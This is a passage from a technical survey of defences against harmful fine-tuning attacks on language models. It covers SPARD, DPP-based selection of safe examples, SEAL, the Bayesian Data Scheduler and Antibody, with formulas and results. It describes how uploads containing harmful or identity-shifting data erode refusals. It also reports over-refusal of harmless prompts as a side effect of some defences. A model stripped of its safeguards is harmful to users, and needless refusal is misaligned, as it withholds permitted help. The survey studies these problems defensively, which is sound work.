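It then computes the safety loss at $\theta^+$. If the loss is no higher than $\tau$, the weights stay where they are. Otherwise the software should move them to the nearest point at which the loss is back to $\tau$. Finding that point exactly would be very hard, so SPARD replaces the safety loss with a straight-line approximation around $\theta^+$. With $g = \nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^+)$,

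$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^+) + g \cdot (\theta - \theta^+)$$

Under this approximation, the acceptable weights are all the points on one side of a flat boundary, and $g$ is perpendicular to that boundary. The shortest route to it therefore runs directly against $g$. Moving by $-\alpha g$ lowers the approximate loss by $\alpha \lVert g \rVert^2$, and the loss has to fall by $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^+) - \tau$, so

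$$\alpha = \frac{L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^+) - \tau}{\lVert g \rVert^2}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^+ - \alpha g$$

Unlike SafeGrad, SPARD changes the customer's update only when the safety loss exceeds $\tau$, so it restricts task learning less. Because $\tau$ is a fixed limit on the current loss, SPARD also repairs damage left over from earlier steps.

The software checks only one safe example per step, so a low loss on one example can't offset a high loss on another. This partly answers Entesari and Fazlyab's objection that a limit on the average loss can hide a few severe failures. But the software corrects a severe failure on an example only when it happens to draw that example.

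### The cap on the correction

The exact correction can be very large if $g$ is short, so Chen and colleagues cap it:

$$\alpha = \min\left(\frac{L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^+) - \tau}{\lVert g \rVert^2},\; \eta_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

The SPARD paper describes the cap as a trust region, a neighbourhood small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold. It sets $\eta_{\text{safe}}$ to 0.00005, the same as the learning rate for the customer's data, and $\tau$ to 0.2.

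Suppose the safety loss is 0.5 and the gradient $g$ is (3, 4), so its squared length is 25. The exact formula gives $\alpha = 0.3/25 = 0.012$, which moves the weights by (−0.036, −0.048) and lowers the approximate loss to the threshold of 0.2. The cap limits $\alpha$ to 0.00005, which is 240 times smaller and lowers the approximate loss only to 0.49875. The exact correction would fit under the cap only if the gradient's squared length were at least 6,000 at the same loss, or if the loss were at most 0.00125 above the threshold with the same gradient.

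The software therefore almost never applies the exact projection unless gradients are very long. Instead, whenever the loss on the current safe example is above 0.2, it takes an ordinary gradient step on that example, at the same learning rate as the customer's step. This is close to Lisa's alternation with one safe step per customer step and no proximal term, except that it also skips safe examples the model already answers well. In a plain-language summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen and colleagues write that after an update that makes the model less safe, SPARD "mathematically corrects it back to a safe state". That describes the uncapped method better than the capped one they mostly tested.

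They argue that the shortfall doesn't matter much, because any excess loss persists into the next step and triggers another correction. This works as long as the corrections keep pace with the damage. In the toy model, each capped correction raises the log-odds of refusal by an amount proportional to $1-r$, while a customer batch with harmful ratio $p$ lowers them in proportion to $pr$. If SPARD corrects at every step, the two balance at

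$$r = \frac{1}{1+p}$$

With 10% harmful data, refusal would settle at 91%, so the corrections are strong enough to keep it at the 82% that the threshold requires. Above about 22% harmful data, they are too weak to do this, and with 50%, refusal would settle at 67%. The exact projection has no such limit. These percentages come from a toy model, and Chen and colleagues tested only one harmful ratio, so nobody knows where a real model would pass this point, if it does. But the cap does limit the weight on safety to 1, which is the kind of setting that SPARD was supposed to make unnecessary.

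In the published algorithm, both moves are plain gradient steps, but the experiments used AdamW, as SafeGrad's did. The arithmetic above follows the algorithm, so it may not match the software exactly.

In the main test, with Qwen-2.5-7B and GSM8K, removing the cap lowered the average ASR from 9.5% to 5.0%, and on one of the four attacks from 7.9% to zero. Task accuracy also fell, from 85.8% to 81.9%. The model had scored 77.7% before fine-tuning and 86.8% after undefended fine-tuning, so it kept 89% of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning with the cap and 46% without it.

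Entesari and Fazlyab found a similar trade-off with their own method. At their settings, its closed-form correction is essentially the same as SPARD's, but it has no cap and uses a different constraint. This constraint allows the loss to rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the safe examples. They replace this all-or-nothing count with a smoother one that has a usable gradient. They tested the method on Qwen-3.5-4B with a harmful ratio of 50%, using the BeaverTails moderation classifier as the judge.

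| | ASR after SST-2 | SST-2 accuracy | ASR after GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the customer's data | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Undefended | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Uncapped correction | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The uncapped correction kept the ASR near its starting point even with so much harmful data. It made little difference to accuracy on film reviews, but on maths the model gained less than 10 points, compared with 46 for undefended training. SPARD's cap gives up some safety to avoid this kind of accuracy loss.

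### Scoring safe examples for relevance

If the software corrects the model with one safe example at a time, the choice of examples could matter a lot. Chen and colleagues start with a pool of harmful requests paired with safe answers. They turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, by averaging the final-layer activations of the original model over all tokens. The relevance of safe example $i$ is its cosine similarity to the closest example in the customer's upload:

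$$q_i = \max_{z \,\in\, \text{upload}} \cos(e_i, e_z)$$

Any harmful examples are part of the upload, so a safe example can score highly by resembling a single harmful request. When the customer's task is school mathematics, most of the relevance probably comes from such resemblance, since few refusals look like maths problems. In a plot of the embeddings, the safe examples with the highest scores cluster tightly around the attack data.

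To test whether relevance helps, the researchers trained on GSM8K with harmful BeaverTails examples and varied the average similarity of the safe set. The ASR fell from 68.8% with dissimilar safe examples to 11.4% with fairly similar ones, then rose to 16.6% when the average similarity reached about 0.94. They attribute the rise to redundancy among the most similar examples, which all cover the same few kinds of harm.

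### Determinantal point processes

To avoid redundancy, SPARD uses a determinantal point process (DPP). This is a probability distribution over the subsets of a collection that favours subsets whose members differ from one another. It starts from a matrix $L$ whose entry $L_{ij}$ is the similarity between items $i$ and $j$. For a subset $C$, let $L_C$ be the part of the matrix that covers only its members. Then

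$$P(C) = \frac{\det(L_C)}{\det(I + L)}$$

The denominator is the same for every subset and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The determinant in the numerator is the squared volume of the shape spanned by the members' feature vectors. For two items with similarity $s$, it is $1 - s^2$, which falls from 1 for unrelated examples to 0 for identical ones, so a pair of duplicates has zero probability of being chosen.

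An ordinary DPP takes no account of the customer's data. Chen and colleagues bring in relevance by multiplying each entry of the matrix by $(q_i q_j)^\beta$, which changes the numerator to

$$\det(\hat{L}_C) = \left(\prod_{i \in C} q_i^{2\beta}\right) \det(L_C)$$

The product rewards relevance and the determinant rewards diversity. The exponent $\beta$ sets the balance. At $\beta = 0$, relevance has no effect.

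Suppose the provider wants to choose two of three safe examples, A, B and C. A and B each have a relevance of 0.9 but are near-duplicates, with a similarity of 0.95. C has a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others. The table shows $\det(\hat{L}_C)$ for each possible pair.

| Pair | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 4$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (near-duplicates) | 0.098 | 0.0181 | 0.00144 |
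| A and C (distinct) | 0.960 | 0.0238 | 0.00009 |

SPARD slightly favours the distinct pair at $\beta = 4$, the value used in the experiments, but favours the near-duplicates by a factor of 15 at $\beta = 10$. The preference switches at a $\beta$ of about 4.6.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that SPARD worked about equally well for any $\beta$ from 4 to 10, probably because real relevance scores are much closer together than in this example. In the GSM8K test, 69% of the pool scored above 0.9. If A and B had a relevance of 0.95 and C had 0.90, SPARD would choose the near-duplicates only when $\beta$ exceeded about 21. This closeness is also why the researchers use an exponent, which magnifies small differences between high scores.

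Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so SPARD builds one greedily:

1. Choose the example with the highest relevance.
2. For every remaining example $i$, compute the gain $\hat{L}_{ii} - v_i^\top \hat{L}_C^{-1} v_i$, where $v_i$ lists its weighted similarities to the examples chosen so far.
3. Add the example with the largest gain, and repeat until the safe set is 3% of the size of the customer's data.

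The gain is the factor by which the new example multiplies the determinant. It is large when the example is relevant and differs from those already chosen. In the case above with $\beta = 4$, A and B tie for first place, and the algorithm picks A. The gain is then 0.042 for B and 0.055 for C, so it adds C. With $\beta = 10$, the gains are 0.0119 and 0.0008, so it adds B. The algorithm updates its earlier calculations instead of repeating them, so choosing $k$ examples from $N$ takes time proportional to $Nk^2$. Computing the embeddings took 3.4 minutes on one GPU, and the selection took 0.12 seconds.

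### Results against four attacks

Chen and colleagues built four attacks from two sources of harmful examples. BeaverTails consists of questions and LAT-Harmful of instructions, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote each in the other form, which made four collections. Each attack added harmful examples equal to 10% of the customer's benign data. The safe pool came from the same four collections, which favours any method that looks for similar examples. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the ASR counts every rating above 2, which makes it stricter than the measure Qi and colleagues used. The table shows averages over the four attacks.

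| | Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K: ASR | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K: ASR | Accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B, OpenBookQA: ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.0% | 77.7% | 30.6% | 62.3% | 19.0% | 77.6% |
| Undefended | 87.9% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 72.3% | 40.3% | 83.7% |
| PTST | 74.6% | 85.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% | 30.3% | 83.3% |
| SafeInstr | 73.6% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 72.2% | 41.7% | 84.2% |
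| Lisa | 19.1% | 78.5% | 24.2% | 65.0% | 18.8% | 78.9% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2% | 85.7% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 20.6% | 83.3% |
| SPARD | 9.5% | 85.8% | 12.1% | 71.2% | 14.5% | 83.3% |

OpenBookQA is a set of school science questions. Training on it damaged the undefended models much less than training on GSM8K did, perhaps because it lasted three epochs instead of ten.

Lisa came closest to SPARD on safety, but partly by preventing the model from learning. Its accuracy on GSM8K was less than one point above the original Qwen model's. SPARD was safer than Lisa and about seven points more accurate. On OpenBookQA, though, Lisa was safer by about one point or less against the two attacks built from LAT-Harmful.

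SafeGrad's results on Llama are strange. Its ASR reached 98.4% on one attack, about the same as with no defence, and yet accuracy rose only two points above the original model's. A defence that holds back learning would normally give some protection in return. The settings may not have suited this model, so the 60-point gap between SafeGrad and SPARD on Llama probably overstates the difference between the methods. In further tests against the BeaverTails attack, the gaps were smaller:

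| Model and task | Undefended ASR | Lisa | SafeGrad | SPARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SST-2 | 44.4% | 26.8% | 33.4% | 21.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, writing code | 65.2% | 27.2% | 35.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B, GSM8K | 76.4% | 19.6% | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, GSM8K | 24.0% | 19.8% | 20.8% | 11.6% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, GSM8K (all weights) | 74.0% | 69.0% | 23.2% | 17.4% |

SPARD had the lowest ASR every time, and its accuracy was never more than a point below that of undefended training. The last row shows that SPARD also works without LoRA, since the correction applies to whichever weights the provider trains.

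SPARD lengthened the fine-tuning of Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K by only 8%, including the time spent selecting safe examples, while SafeGrad lengthened it by 54%. SPARD adds little time because it uses a batch of one safe example and calculates the safety gradient only when the loss is above the threshold.

All of these figures come from SPARD's designers. Kim and colleagues describe SPARD in their WSR-Tune paper but don't test it, and Entesari and Fazlyab leave it out of their comparison.

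### How much the selection adds

Chen and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the safe examples, both with SPARD's correction and with ordinary training on the mixed data. The table shows average ASRs for Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K. The figure for random examples without the correction is the SafeInstr result above, which used the same proportion of safe data.

| Safe examples | Ordinary training | With SPARD's correction |
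|---|---|---|
| Least relevant | 82.1% | 58.8% |
| Random | 73.6% | 15.9% |
| Most relevant | 74.6% | 16.5% |
| Relevant and diverse | 74.9% | 9.5% |

Without the correction, the provider's choice of examples made little difference as long as it avoided the least relevant ones, and random examples did about as well as the rest. With the correction, random examples lowered the ASR to 15.9%, below Lisa's 19.1%. Choosing examples for both relevance and diversity lowered it by another 6.4 points.

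Choosing examples for relevance alone worked no better than choosing them at random. Most of the pool was already highly relevant, so a random sample would contain plenty of relevant examples and more variety. That would help explain why the result differs from the earlier test, where ASR fell steeply as similarity rose. Relevance seems to be more a minimum requirement than something to maximise.

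The drop from 73.6% to 15.9% may come partly or wholly from the extra weight SPARD gives the safe examples, rather than from the projection. In ordinary training, the safe examples get a weight of about 3%. SPARD can take a full safe step after every customer step, which raises their weight about 33-fold whenever the loss is above the threshold. SafeGrad's comparison with SafeInstr had a similar problem. A run that took one safe step after every customer step, with no threshold and no formula, would show how much of the drop comes from the extra weight alone, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

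They also varied the number of safe examples. With none, the ASR was above 80%. It was lowest when the safe set was 3% to 5% of the size of the customer's data. Beyond that it rose slightly, and they attribute the rise to redundant or less relevant examples. A provider therefore needs few safe examples per job, but it needs a large pool to choose them from.

### Whether safe data should resemble the customer's

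SPARD's preference for similar examples appears to contradict Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025). *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* examines the data developers use for safety training before customers fine-tune the model. The researchers trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on general conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose the safety examples most similar to a later customer task, those least similar to it, or a random set. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on the task and measured its ASR with the BeaverTails moderation classifier.

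With 5,000 safety examples, the models were about equally safe at first, with ASRs close to 7%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the ASR was 44.7% for the model with similar safety data, 41.3% for random data and 39.7% for dissimilar data. The gap widened when the researchers also added safe examples during fine-tuning, as in SafeInstr, with ASRs of 27.7%, 23.0% and 17.3% in the same order. But after fine-tuning on 100 plainly harmful examples, the ASRs were 67.0%, 66.7% and 69.7%, so dissimilar data didn't help against a direct attack on this model. On the 13-billion-parameter version, it lowered the ASR by about four percentage points.

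Chen and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as evidence that relevant safety data helps, which is the reverse of its main finding. Both results can be true because the safety data is used at different stages. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a model overfits if its safety training covers only a narrow range close to the customer's task, and then loses its safeguards when it trains on that task. SPARD instead uses safe examples to correct the model at every step of the customer's training. Damage from harmful data is then more likely to show up on safe examples that resemble that data, and correcting the model with those examples is more likely to undo it.

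A provider usually can't choose its original safety data to suit each customer, because it doesn't know who will turn up. Hsiung and colleagues propose keeping several safety-trained models and fine-tuning whichever one has the safety data least similar to the upload. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, look for a selection that works without any knowledge of the customer. They give each safety example a weight $\gamma_i(w)$ and adjust the underlying scores $w$ to solve

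$$\min_w \; f\big(\theta^*(w) - \alpha \nabla h(\theta^*(w))\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \gamma_i(w)\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on safety example $i$, $h$ is the loss on a set of harmful examples, and $f$ is the loss on held-out safe ones. $\theta^*(w)$ denotes the parameters of a model trained on the weighted safety data. The formula simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning from there and measures how safe the model still is. Safety examples whose effect survives that step get higher scores. Solving this exactly would be too slow, so the researchers approximate the inner training with a single gradient step and ignore second derivatives.

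The SPARD paper tests its selection method by choosing 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails safety examples to train Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuning the model on GSM8K. Averaged over fine-tuning sets with 0% to 30% harmful data, the attack success rate was 61.6%, compared with 62.1% using all the safety examples and 65.1% using a random 5,000. The selection took 3.9 hours, but the provider does it only once, and it cut safety training from 3.0 hours to 1.3. A provider can therefore discard more than half of this data without losing safety, but selecting better examples at this stage does little to stop harmful fine-tuning.

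Liu, Mu and colleagues also tested choosing dissimilar examples, which did far worse than random selection, with an ASR of 76.7%. On another set of safety data, dissimilar and random selection were about equal. Answer quality may be one reason. Hsiung and colleagues replaced the BeaverTails answers with ones from Llama-2-7B-Chat, so all of their subsets contained consistent safe answers. In a noisier collection, the examples least like the customer's task may be bad ones.

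The quality of the safe answers may matter more than either similarity or diversity. *DataRx* selects the examples that the model most needs. For each harmful request, it uses the model's activations to measure how much more the reference answer looks like a refusal than the model's own answer does, then chooses the examples with the largest gaps. The tests used Llama-3-8B on seven harmless customer tasks, with one safe example added for every 100 of the customer's. According to *DataRx*, random BeaverTails examples raised the average ASR from 20.2% to 59.2%. Spreading the choice evenly across categories of harm gave 27.9%, still worse than adding no safe examples, and DataRx's choice gave 13.7%. With Aegis, random examples gave 7.5%.

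During training, SPARD's threshold does something similar to DataRx's selection, because it skips safe examples that the model already answers well. But neither the threshold nor the relevance score tests whether the reference answer is safe. A model that refuses properly will have a high loss on an unsafe reference answer, so SPARD would keep correcting the model towards that answer. A provider would need to clean its pool of safe examples first, especially if it draws on BeaverTails as Chen and colleagues did.

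### Over-refusal and other limits

SPARD leaves models safer than they were before fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the ASR was 9.5% for Qwen and 12.1% for Llama, compared with 19.0% and 30.6% for the original models. This is welcome if the original models were too permissive, but it means the safe examples taught them to refuse requests they used to answer. SafeGrad's KL loss should avoid this. SPARD stops correcting for an example once its loss is below 0.2, which may limit the added refusals.

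Chen and colleagues don't measure over-refusal, which Bianchi and colleagues call exaggerated safety. SPARD's test tasks cover maths, science questions, film reviews and code, and a model could do well on all of them while refusing harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. *DataRx* reports that over-refusal on XSTest, a benchmark of such questions, generally rises as the ASR falls. Whether SPARD also increases over-refusal is the most important question its tests leave open, since a customer with honest data would notice that problem first.

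The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee training will end with the safety loss below the threshold, because the correction relies on a first-order approximation.

The SPARD paper also discusses customers whose data is unlike anything in the safe pool. It predicts that the relevance scores would then be nearly equal, so the selection would fall back "gracefully" on diversity alone, and it suggests that the provider add safe examples from the customer's field. The paper's ablation gives some reason to doubt that diversity alone would be enough, because the ASR was 58.8% even with the correction when the safe examples were the least relevant in the pool. If nothing in the pool resembles the harmful part of an upload, choosing varied examples may not help much, and the provider would have to find suitable ones before training starts.

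## SEAL, the Bayesian Data Scheduler and Antibody: giving each customer example a weight

SPARD corrects the damage after each step on the customer's data. A provider can also try to limit the damage in advance by giving each customer example a weight, so that harmful examples contribute little to the update. SEAL uses these weights to rank an upload before fine-tuning, while the Bayesian Data Scheduler and Antibody apply them during training. All three methods treat an example as harmful when a safety-trained model gives its answer a low probability. The scheduler and Antibody kept the ASR below 2% in most of their designers' tests, but neither relies on weights alone. The scheduler also trains on safe examples throughout, and Antibody needs a model that the provider has hardened beforehand.

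### SEAL's nested problem

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, treat the choice of weights as a bilevel problem, which is one optimisation nested inside another. Each of the customer's $n$ examples has an adjustable score $w_i$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{w_j}}$$

The inner problem fits a model to the weighted customer data. The outer problem adjusts the scores until that model has the lowest possible loss on the safe set:

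$$\min_w \; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*(w)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i \, \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on customer example $i$. Nobody has to label examples as harmful, because each example's weight depends on how training on it changes the safe loss.

Solving this exactly would take a whole training run for every small change in the scores. Shen and colleagues therefore replace the inner problem with a penalty, and minimise the following over the model and the scores together:

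$$(1-\gamma)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{n}\left[\sum_i \sigma_i \ell_i(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} \sum_i \sigma_i \ell_i(\theta')\right]$$

The bracket is zero when $\theta$ fits the weighted data as well as any model could, and positive otherwise. A larger $\gamma$ brings this closer to the original problem. In the Llama-3 experiment, though, $\gamma$ started at 0 and rose by only 0.03 per epoch for three epochs, so the safe loss kept more than 90% of the weight. The scores therefore probably reflect how badly a model trained mainly on the safe set predicts each example.

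To update the scores, the provider trains two models side by side. One, $\theta$, learns from the safe set and the weighted customer data, and the other, $\hat\theta$, learns from the weighted customer data only. After drawing example $i$, the software changes the scores by

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\hat\theta)\big)\,\nabla_w \sigma_i$$

An example loses weight if $\theta$, the model that also trains on safe data, predicts it worse than $\hat\theta$ does. A harmful answer might have a loss of 2.0 under $\theta$ and 0.2 under $\hat\theta$, a gap of 1.8. A difficult maths problem might have losses of 2.0 and 1.9, a gap of only 0.1, so it would keep most of its weight.

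Training a second model takes a lot of memory, so the main experiments leave it out. Shen and colleagues justify this by assuming that a large model could fit every customer example almost perfectly, which would make $\ell_i(\hat\theta)$ close to zero. The raw loss can then replace the gap, but the harmful answer and the difficult maths problem now both score 2.0.

SEAL uses the finished scores only to rank the examples. The provider keeps a chosen percentage of the upload and fine-tunes the original safety-trained model on it, weighting the kept examples equally and adding no safe examples.

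### What the ranking achieved

In SEAL's main test, the upload combined 90,000 examples from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from attempts to provoke a chatbot. SEAL kept the top 80%. Instead of an ASR, the researchers measured a win rate, the percentage of prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of a model trained on the whole upload. A rate of 50% means no difference. On the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues wrote, the results were:

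| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Merlinite-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 56.3% | 50.0% |
| Whole upload plus safe examples (SafeInstr) | 64.5% | 62.9% |
| SEAL's top 80% | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| SEAL's top 80% plus safe examples | 77.3% | 64.9% |

These figures don't measure how many answers were unsafe, because GPT-4 can rate one refusal above another. In the paper's example of a win, both answers refuse a request to hack a company, but the losing one adds that there are many hacking tutorials online.

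The test was also easier than a provider's real task, because the safe set came from the same source as the benign part of the upload. It contained 112,000 other examples from SlimOrca, not harmful requests paired with refusals. A ranking that only favoured examples resembling SlimOrca would therefore have done well. A provider will rarely have a large, clean sample of each customer's task.

On Merlinite-7B, random selection did about as well as SEAL when the provider kept only 20% of the upload. Training on a random 20% raised the average safety win rate by 15.2 points, and training on SEAL's top 20% raised it by 14.2 or 14.5, depending on which smaller model ranked the examples. A random 20% contains far fewer harmful examples than the full upload and takes fewer training steps, which may be enough to explain its result. SEAL had a clear advantage only at 80%, where it gained 15.7 to 19.1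 points and random selection gained 5.0.

The ranking took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for fine-tuning on the whole upload. Shen and colleagues point out that a provider can reuse a ranking whenever it trains on the same data. But Nguyen and colleagues object that a fine-tuning service gets many different uploads and may use each only once. They add that the provider must choose the percentage to keep without knowing how much of the upload is harmful.

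### Why the scheduler uses softmax weights

Hu and colleagues' Bayesian Data Scheduler updates its scores in nearly the same way as the version of SEAL that needs less compute, but it keeps the model trained alongside the scores. At each step, it draws one batch from the safe set and another from the customer's upload. It updates the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the safe batch plus the weighted loss on the customer batch, then updates the scores to reduce the weighted customer loss.

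The method is Bayesian because it treats the scores and the model as unknowns with a probability distribution. It adds random noise to each step so that training draws a sample from that distribution. With a flat prior, which favours no particular scores, the rule is gradient descent plus noise. This prior worked best, with an ASR of 1.2%, compared with 20.1% to 21.8% for five bell-shaped priors. The paper suggests that the bell-shaped priors imposed incorrect constraints, but this doesn't really explain why the widest, which should hardly have constrained the scores, did about as badly as the others.

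The rule for the scores follows from the softmax. Let $\bar\ell = \sum_k \sigma_k \ell_k$ be the weighted average loss. Raising $w_i$ increases $\sigma_i$ at the rate $\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$ and decreases every other $\sigma_k$ at the rate $\sigma_k\sigma_i$. The derivative of the weighted average is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \bar\ell}{\partial w_i} = \sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)\,\ell_i - \sum_{k \neq i} \sigma_k \sigma_i \ell_k = \sigma_i\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$$

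and a descent step of size $\alpha$ is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha\,\sigma_i\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$$

An example loses weight if its loss is above the weighted average and gains weight if it is below.

Suppose an upload has three examples, with losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0. They start with equal weights of one third, so the weighted average loss is 1.0. With a step size of 1, the first update raises the scores of the two low-loss examples by 0.167 each and lowers the third by 0.333. If the losses stay the same, the weights change as follows:

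| | Each example with loss 0.5 | Example with loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After 1 step | 0.384 | 0.233 |
| After 10 steps | 0.478 | 0.045 |

If each $w_i$ is instead an independent weight, the derivative of $w_i \ell_i$ with respect to $w_i$ is $\ell_i$, which is never negative, so every weight falls. Starting from 1 with a step size of 0.1, the three weights are 0.5, 0.5 and −1.0 after ten steps, and 0, 0 and −3.0 after 20. A negative weight makes training raise the loss on that example. Passing each score through a sigmoid keeps the weight between 0 and 1, but all the weights still shrink towards zero because that is the easiest way to reduce the weighted loss. The softmax prevents this by making the weights add up to 1.

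Hu and colleagues compared the three versions on SST-2 with 10% harmful data. The softmax version had an ASR of 1.2% and a task accuracy of 93.7%. The sigmoid version had an ASR of 16.7% and an accuracy of 92.2%, and the version with raw weights had an ASR of 16.5% and an accuracy of zero. The sigmoid version still learned the task, so its weights can't have shrunk to zero during training.

### The scheduler's results by harmful ratio

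The main competing defence in these tests was Booster, from the designers of Lisa. It prepares a model before any customer data arrives by simulating a harmful training step and training the model to respond less to it. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with uploads of 1,000 examples, in which BeaverTails examples replaced SST-2 film reviews. The BeaverTails moderation classifier was used to identify harmful outputs.

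| Harmful ratio | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster, ASR | 8.3% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 76.6% |
| Scheduler, ASR | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Scheduler, task accuracy | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% | – |

The scheduler's ASR hardly changes, but the comparison with Booster is weak evidence about the effect of weighting. Booster trains only on the customer's data during fine-tuning, while the scheduler also trains on 1,000 safe examples, as many as the customer provides. Removing one part of the scheduler at a time is more informative. At a harmful ratio of 30%, the ASR was 11.2% without the weights and 78.1% without the safe examples. The safe examples seem to provide most of the protection, and the weights seem to prevent most of the remaining harmful responses.

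The Bayesian Data Scheduler carries out safety training and fine-tuning together rather than relying on earlier safety training, so only the safe data keeps the loss on harmful answers high. Without that data, the model quickly learns the harmful answers, and their weights no longer fall.

Some of the drop from 11.2% to 1.2% may also come from a change in the balance between safe and customer data. In the published formula, each safe example has a weight of 1, but the weights of all the customer examples add up to 1. With 1,000 safe examples, the whole upload would count a thousandth as much as the safe set, whereas the two count equally in the run without weights. The software may rescale the weights, as one of the paper's plots does. If it doesn't, a heavier weight on safety could explain much of the improvement, as with SafeGrad and SPARD. It could also help explain why the scheduler kept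 the ASR at 1.7% with only 100 safe examples and 10% harmful data.

The test data may also inflate the results. Nguyen and colleagues found that in the versions of BeaverTails used in several papers, including Booster, the sets for safety training, attack and testing overlap. Hu and colleagues mostly follow Booster's setup, so their model may have been trained on refusals to some of the test requests.

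Hu and colleagues also measured over-refusal on XSTest, where a model trained with the scheduler refused 21.2% of the safe prompts outright and 2.4% in part. For example, it refused to discuss how to poison someone in the video game *The Witcher 3*. The researchers attribute the refusals to the base model's limited understanding of language, but they report no figure for undefended fine-tuning, so the scheduler's contribution is unknown.

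### What "robust at 100%" means

If every customer example is harmful, the softmax can't give them all a low weight, because the weights must add up to 1. Lowering some raises others, and the harmful examples with the lowest losses gain weight. The protection therefore has to come from the safe set. For this test, Hu and colleagues used 5,000 safe examples instead of 1,000 to get a more stable result. In the earlier toy model, 5,000 safe examples against 1,000 harmful ones keep refusal at 83% without any weighting.

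There is also no legitimate task to learn, so the paper gives no accuracy for this test. A provider would do just as well by discarding the upload. The ASR of 1.8% shows that a purely harmful upload didn't overwhelm a safe set five times its size, but it isn't evidence that the weights can pick out harmful examples.

The result with 90% harmful data is better evidence of that. The upload had 100 film reviews and 900 harmful examples, and the model still classified 92.9% of test reviews correctly. The paper's plots show higher weights for most of the reviews and lower ones for almost all the harmful examples. But film reviews are easy to separate from BeaverTails by loss, because their answers are single words that the model soon predicts almost perfectly. Open-ended instructions are a harder test. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the scheduler had an ASR of 2.3% with 10% harmful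 data, against 40.7% without a defence, and the model still learned the task despite the GPT-4-style answers.

A high loss doesn't always mean that an example is harmful. In the worked example above, the third example would lose just as much weight if it were legitimate but difficult. A customer's rare cases may be the ones it most wants the model to learn, yet average test accuracy would barely fall if the model didn't learn them.

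Two further tests changed the attack. In one, Hu and colleagues used out-of-distribution data, meaning harmful data from a different source than the safe set. They took it from AdvBench and from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to produce toxic continuations. At harmful ratios of 10% and 30%, the ASR was 0.8% to 1.9% for the scheduler and 18.2% to 28.4% for Booster. However, the only test requests they describe come from BeaverTails, as does the safe set, so the test might miss a new kind of harm that the model learned from the unfamiliar data.

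The other test was an identity-shifting attack, based on the "obedient agent" examples of Qi and colleagues. The scheduler's ASR was 1.5% to 1.7% at harmful ratios from 10% to 80%, while Booster's rose from 16.2% to 77.4%. But Hu and colleagues added an identity-shifting prompt to uploads that still contained openly harmful examples, so the original attack, which uses non-toxic answers, remains untested. It is probably harder to stop, because a safety-trained model might well give those answers a fairly low loss, and they would then keep or gain weight.

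Storing a score for every example also means that the scores must be learned again for each upload. To avoid this, Hu and colleagues trained a small network of 125 million parameters to read an example and output its score. After the network was trained on one SST-2 upload, the ASR was 2.5% on new SST-2 data and 2.8% on AGNews, without retraining. They report that the ordinary scheduler takes 2.04 minutes per epoch, compared with 2.01 for plain fine-tuning. Processing an extra batch of safe examples at every step should add far more time than that, so the comparison probably includes only the time added by the weights.

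### Antibody's weights

Antibody, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses no safe examples during fine-tuning. It compares the probability that the model gives to the customer's answer $y_i$ with the probability that it gives to a stock refusal $y_r$, such as "I cannot fulfill your request":

$$r_i = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

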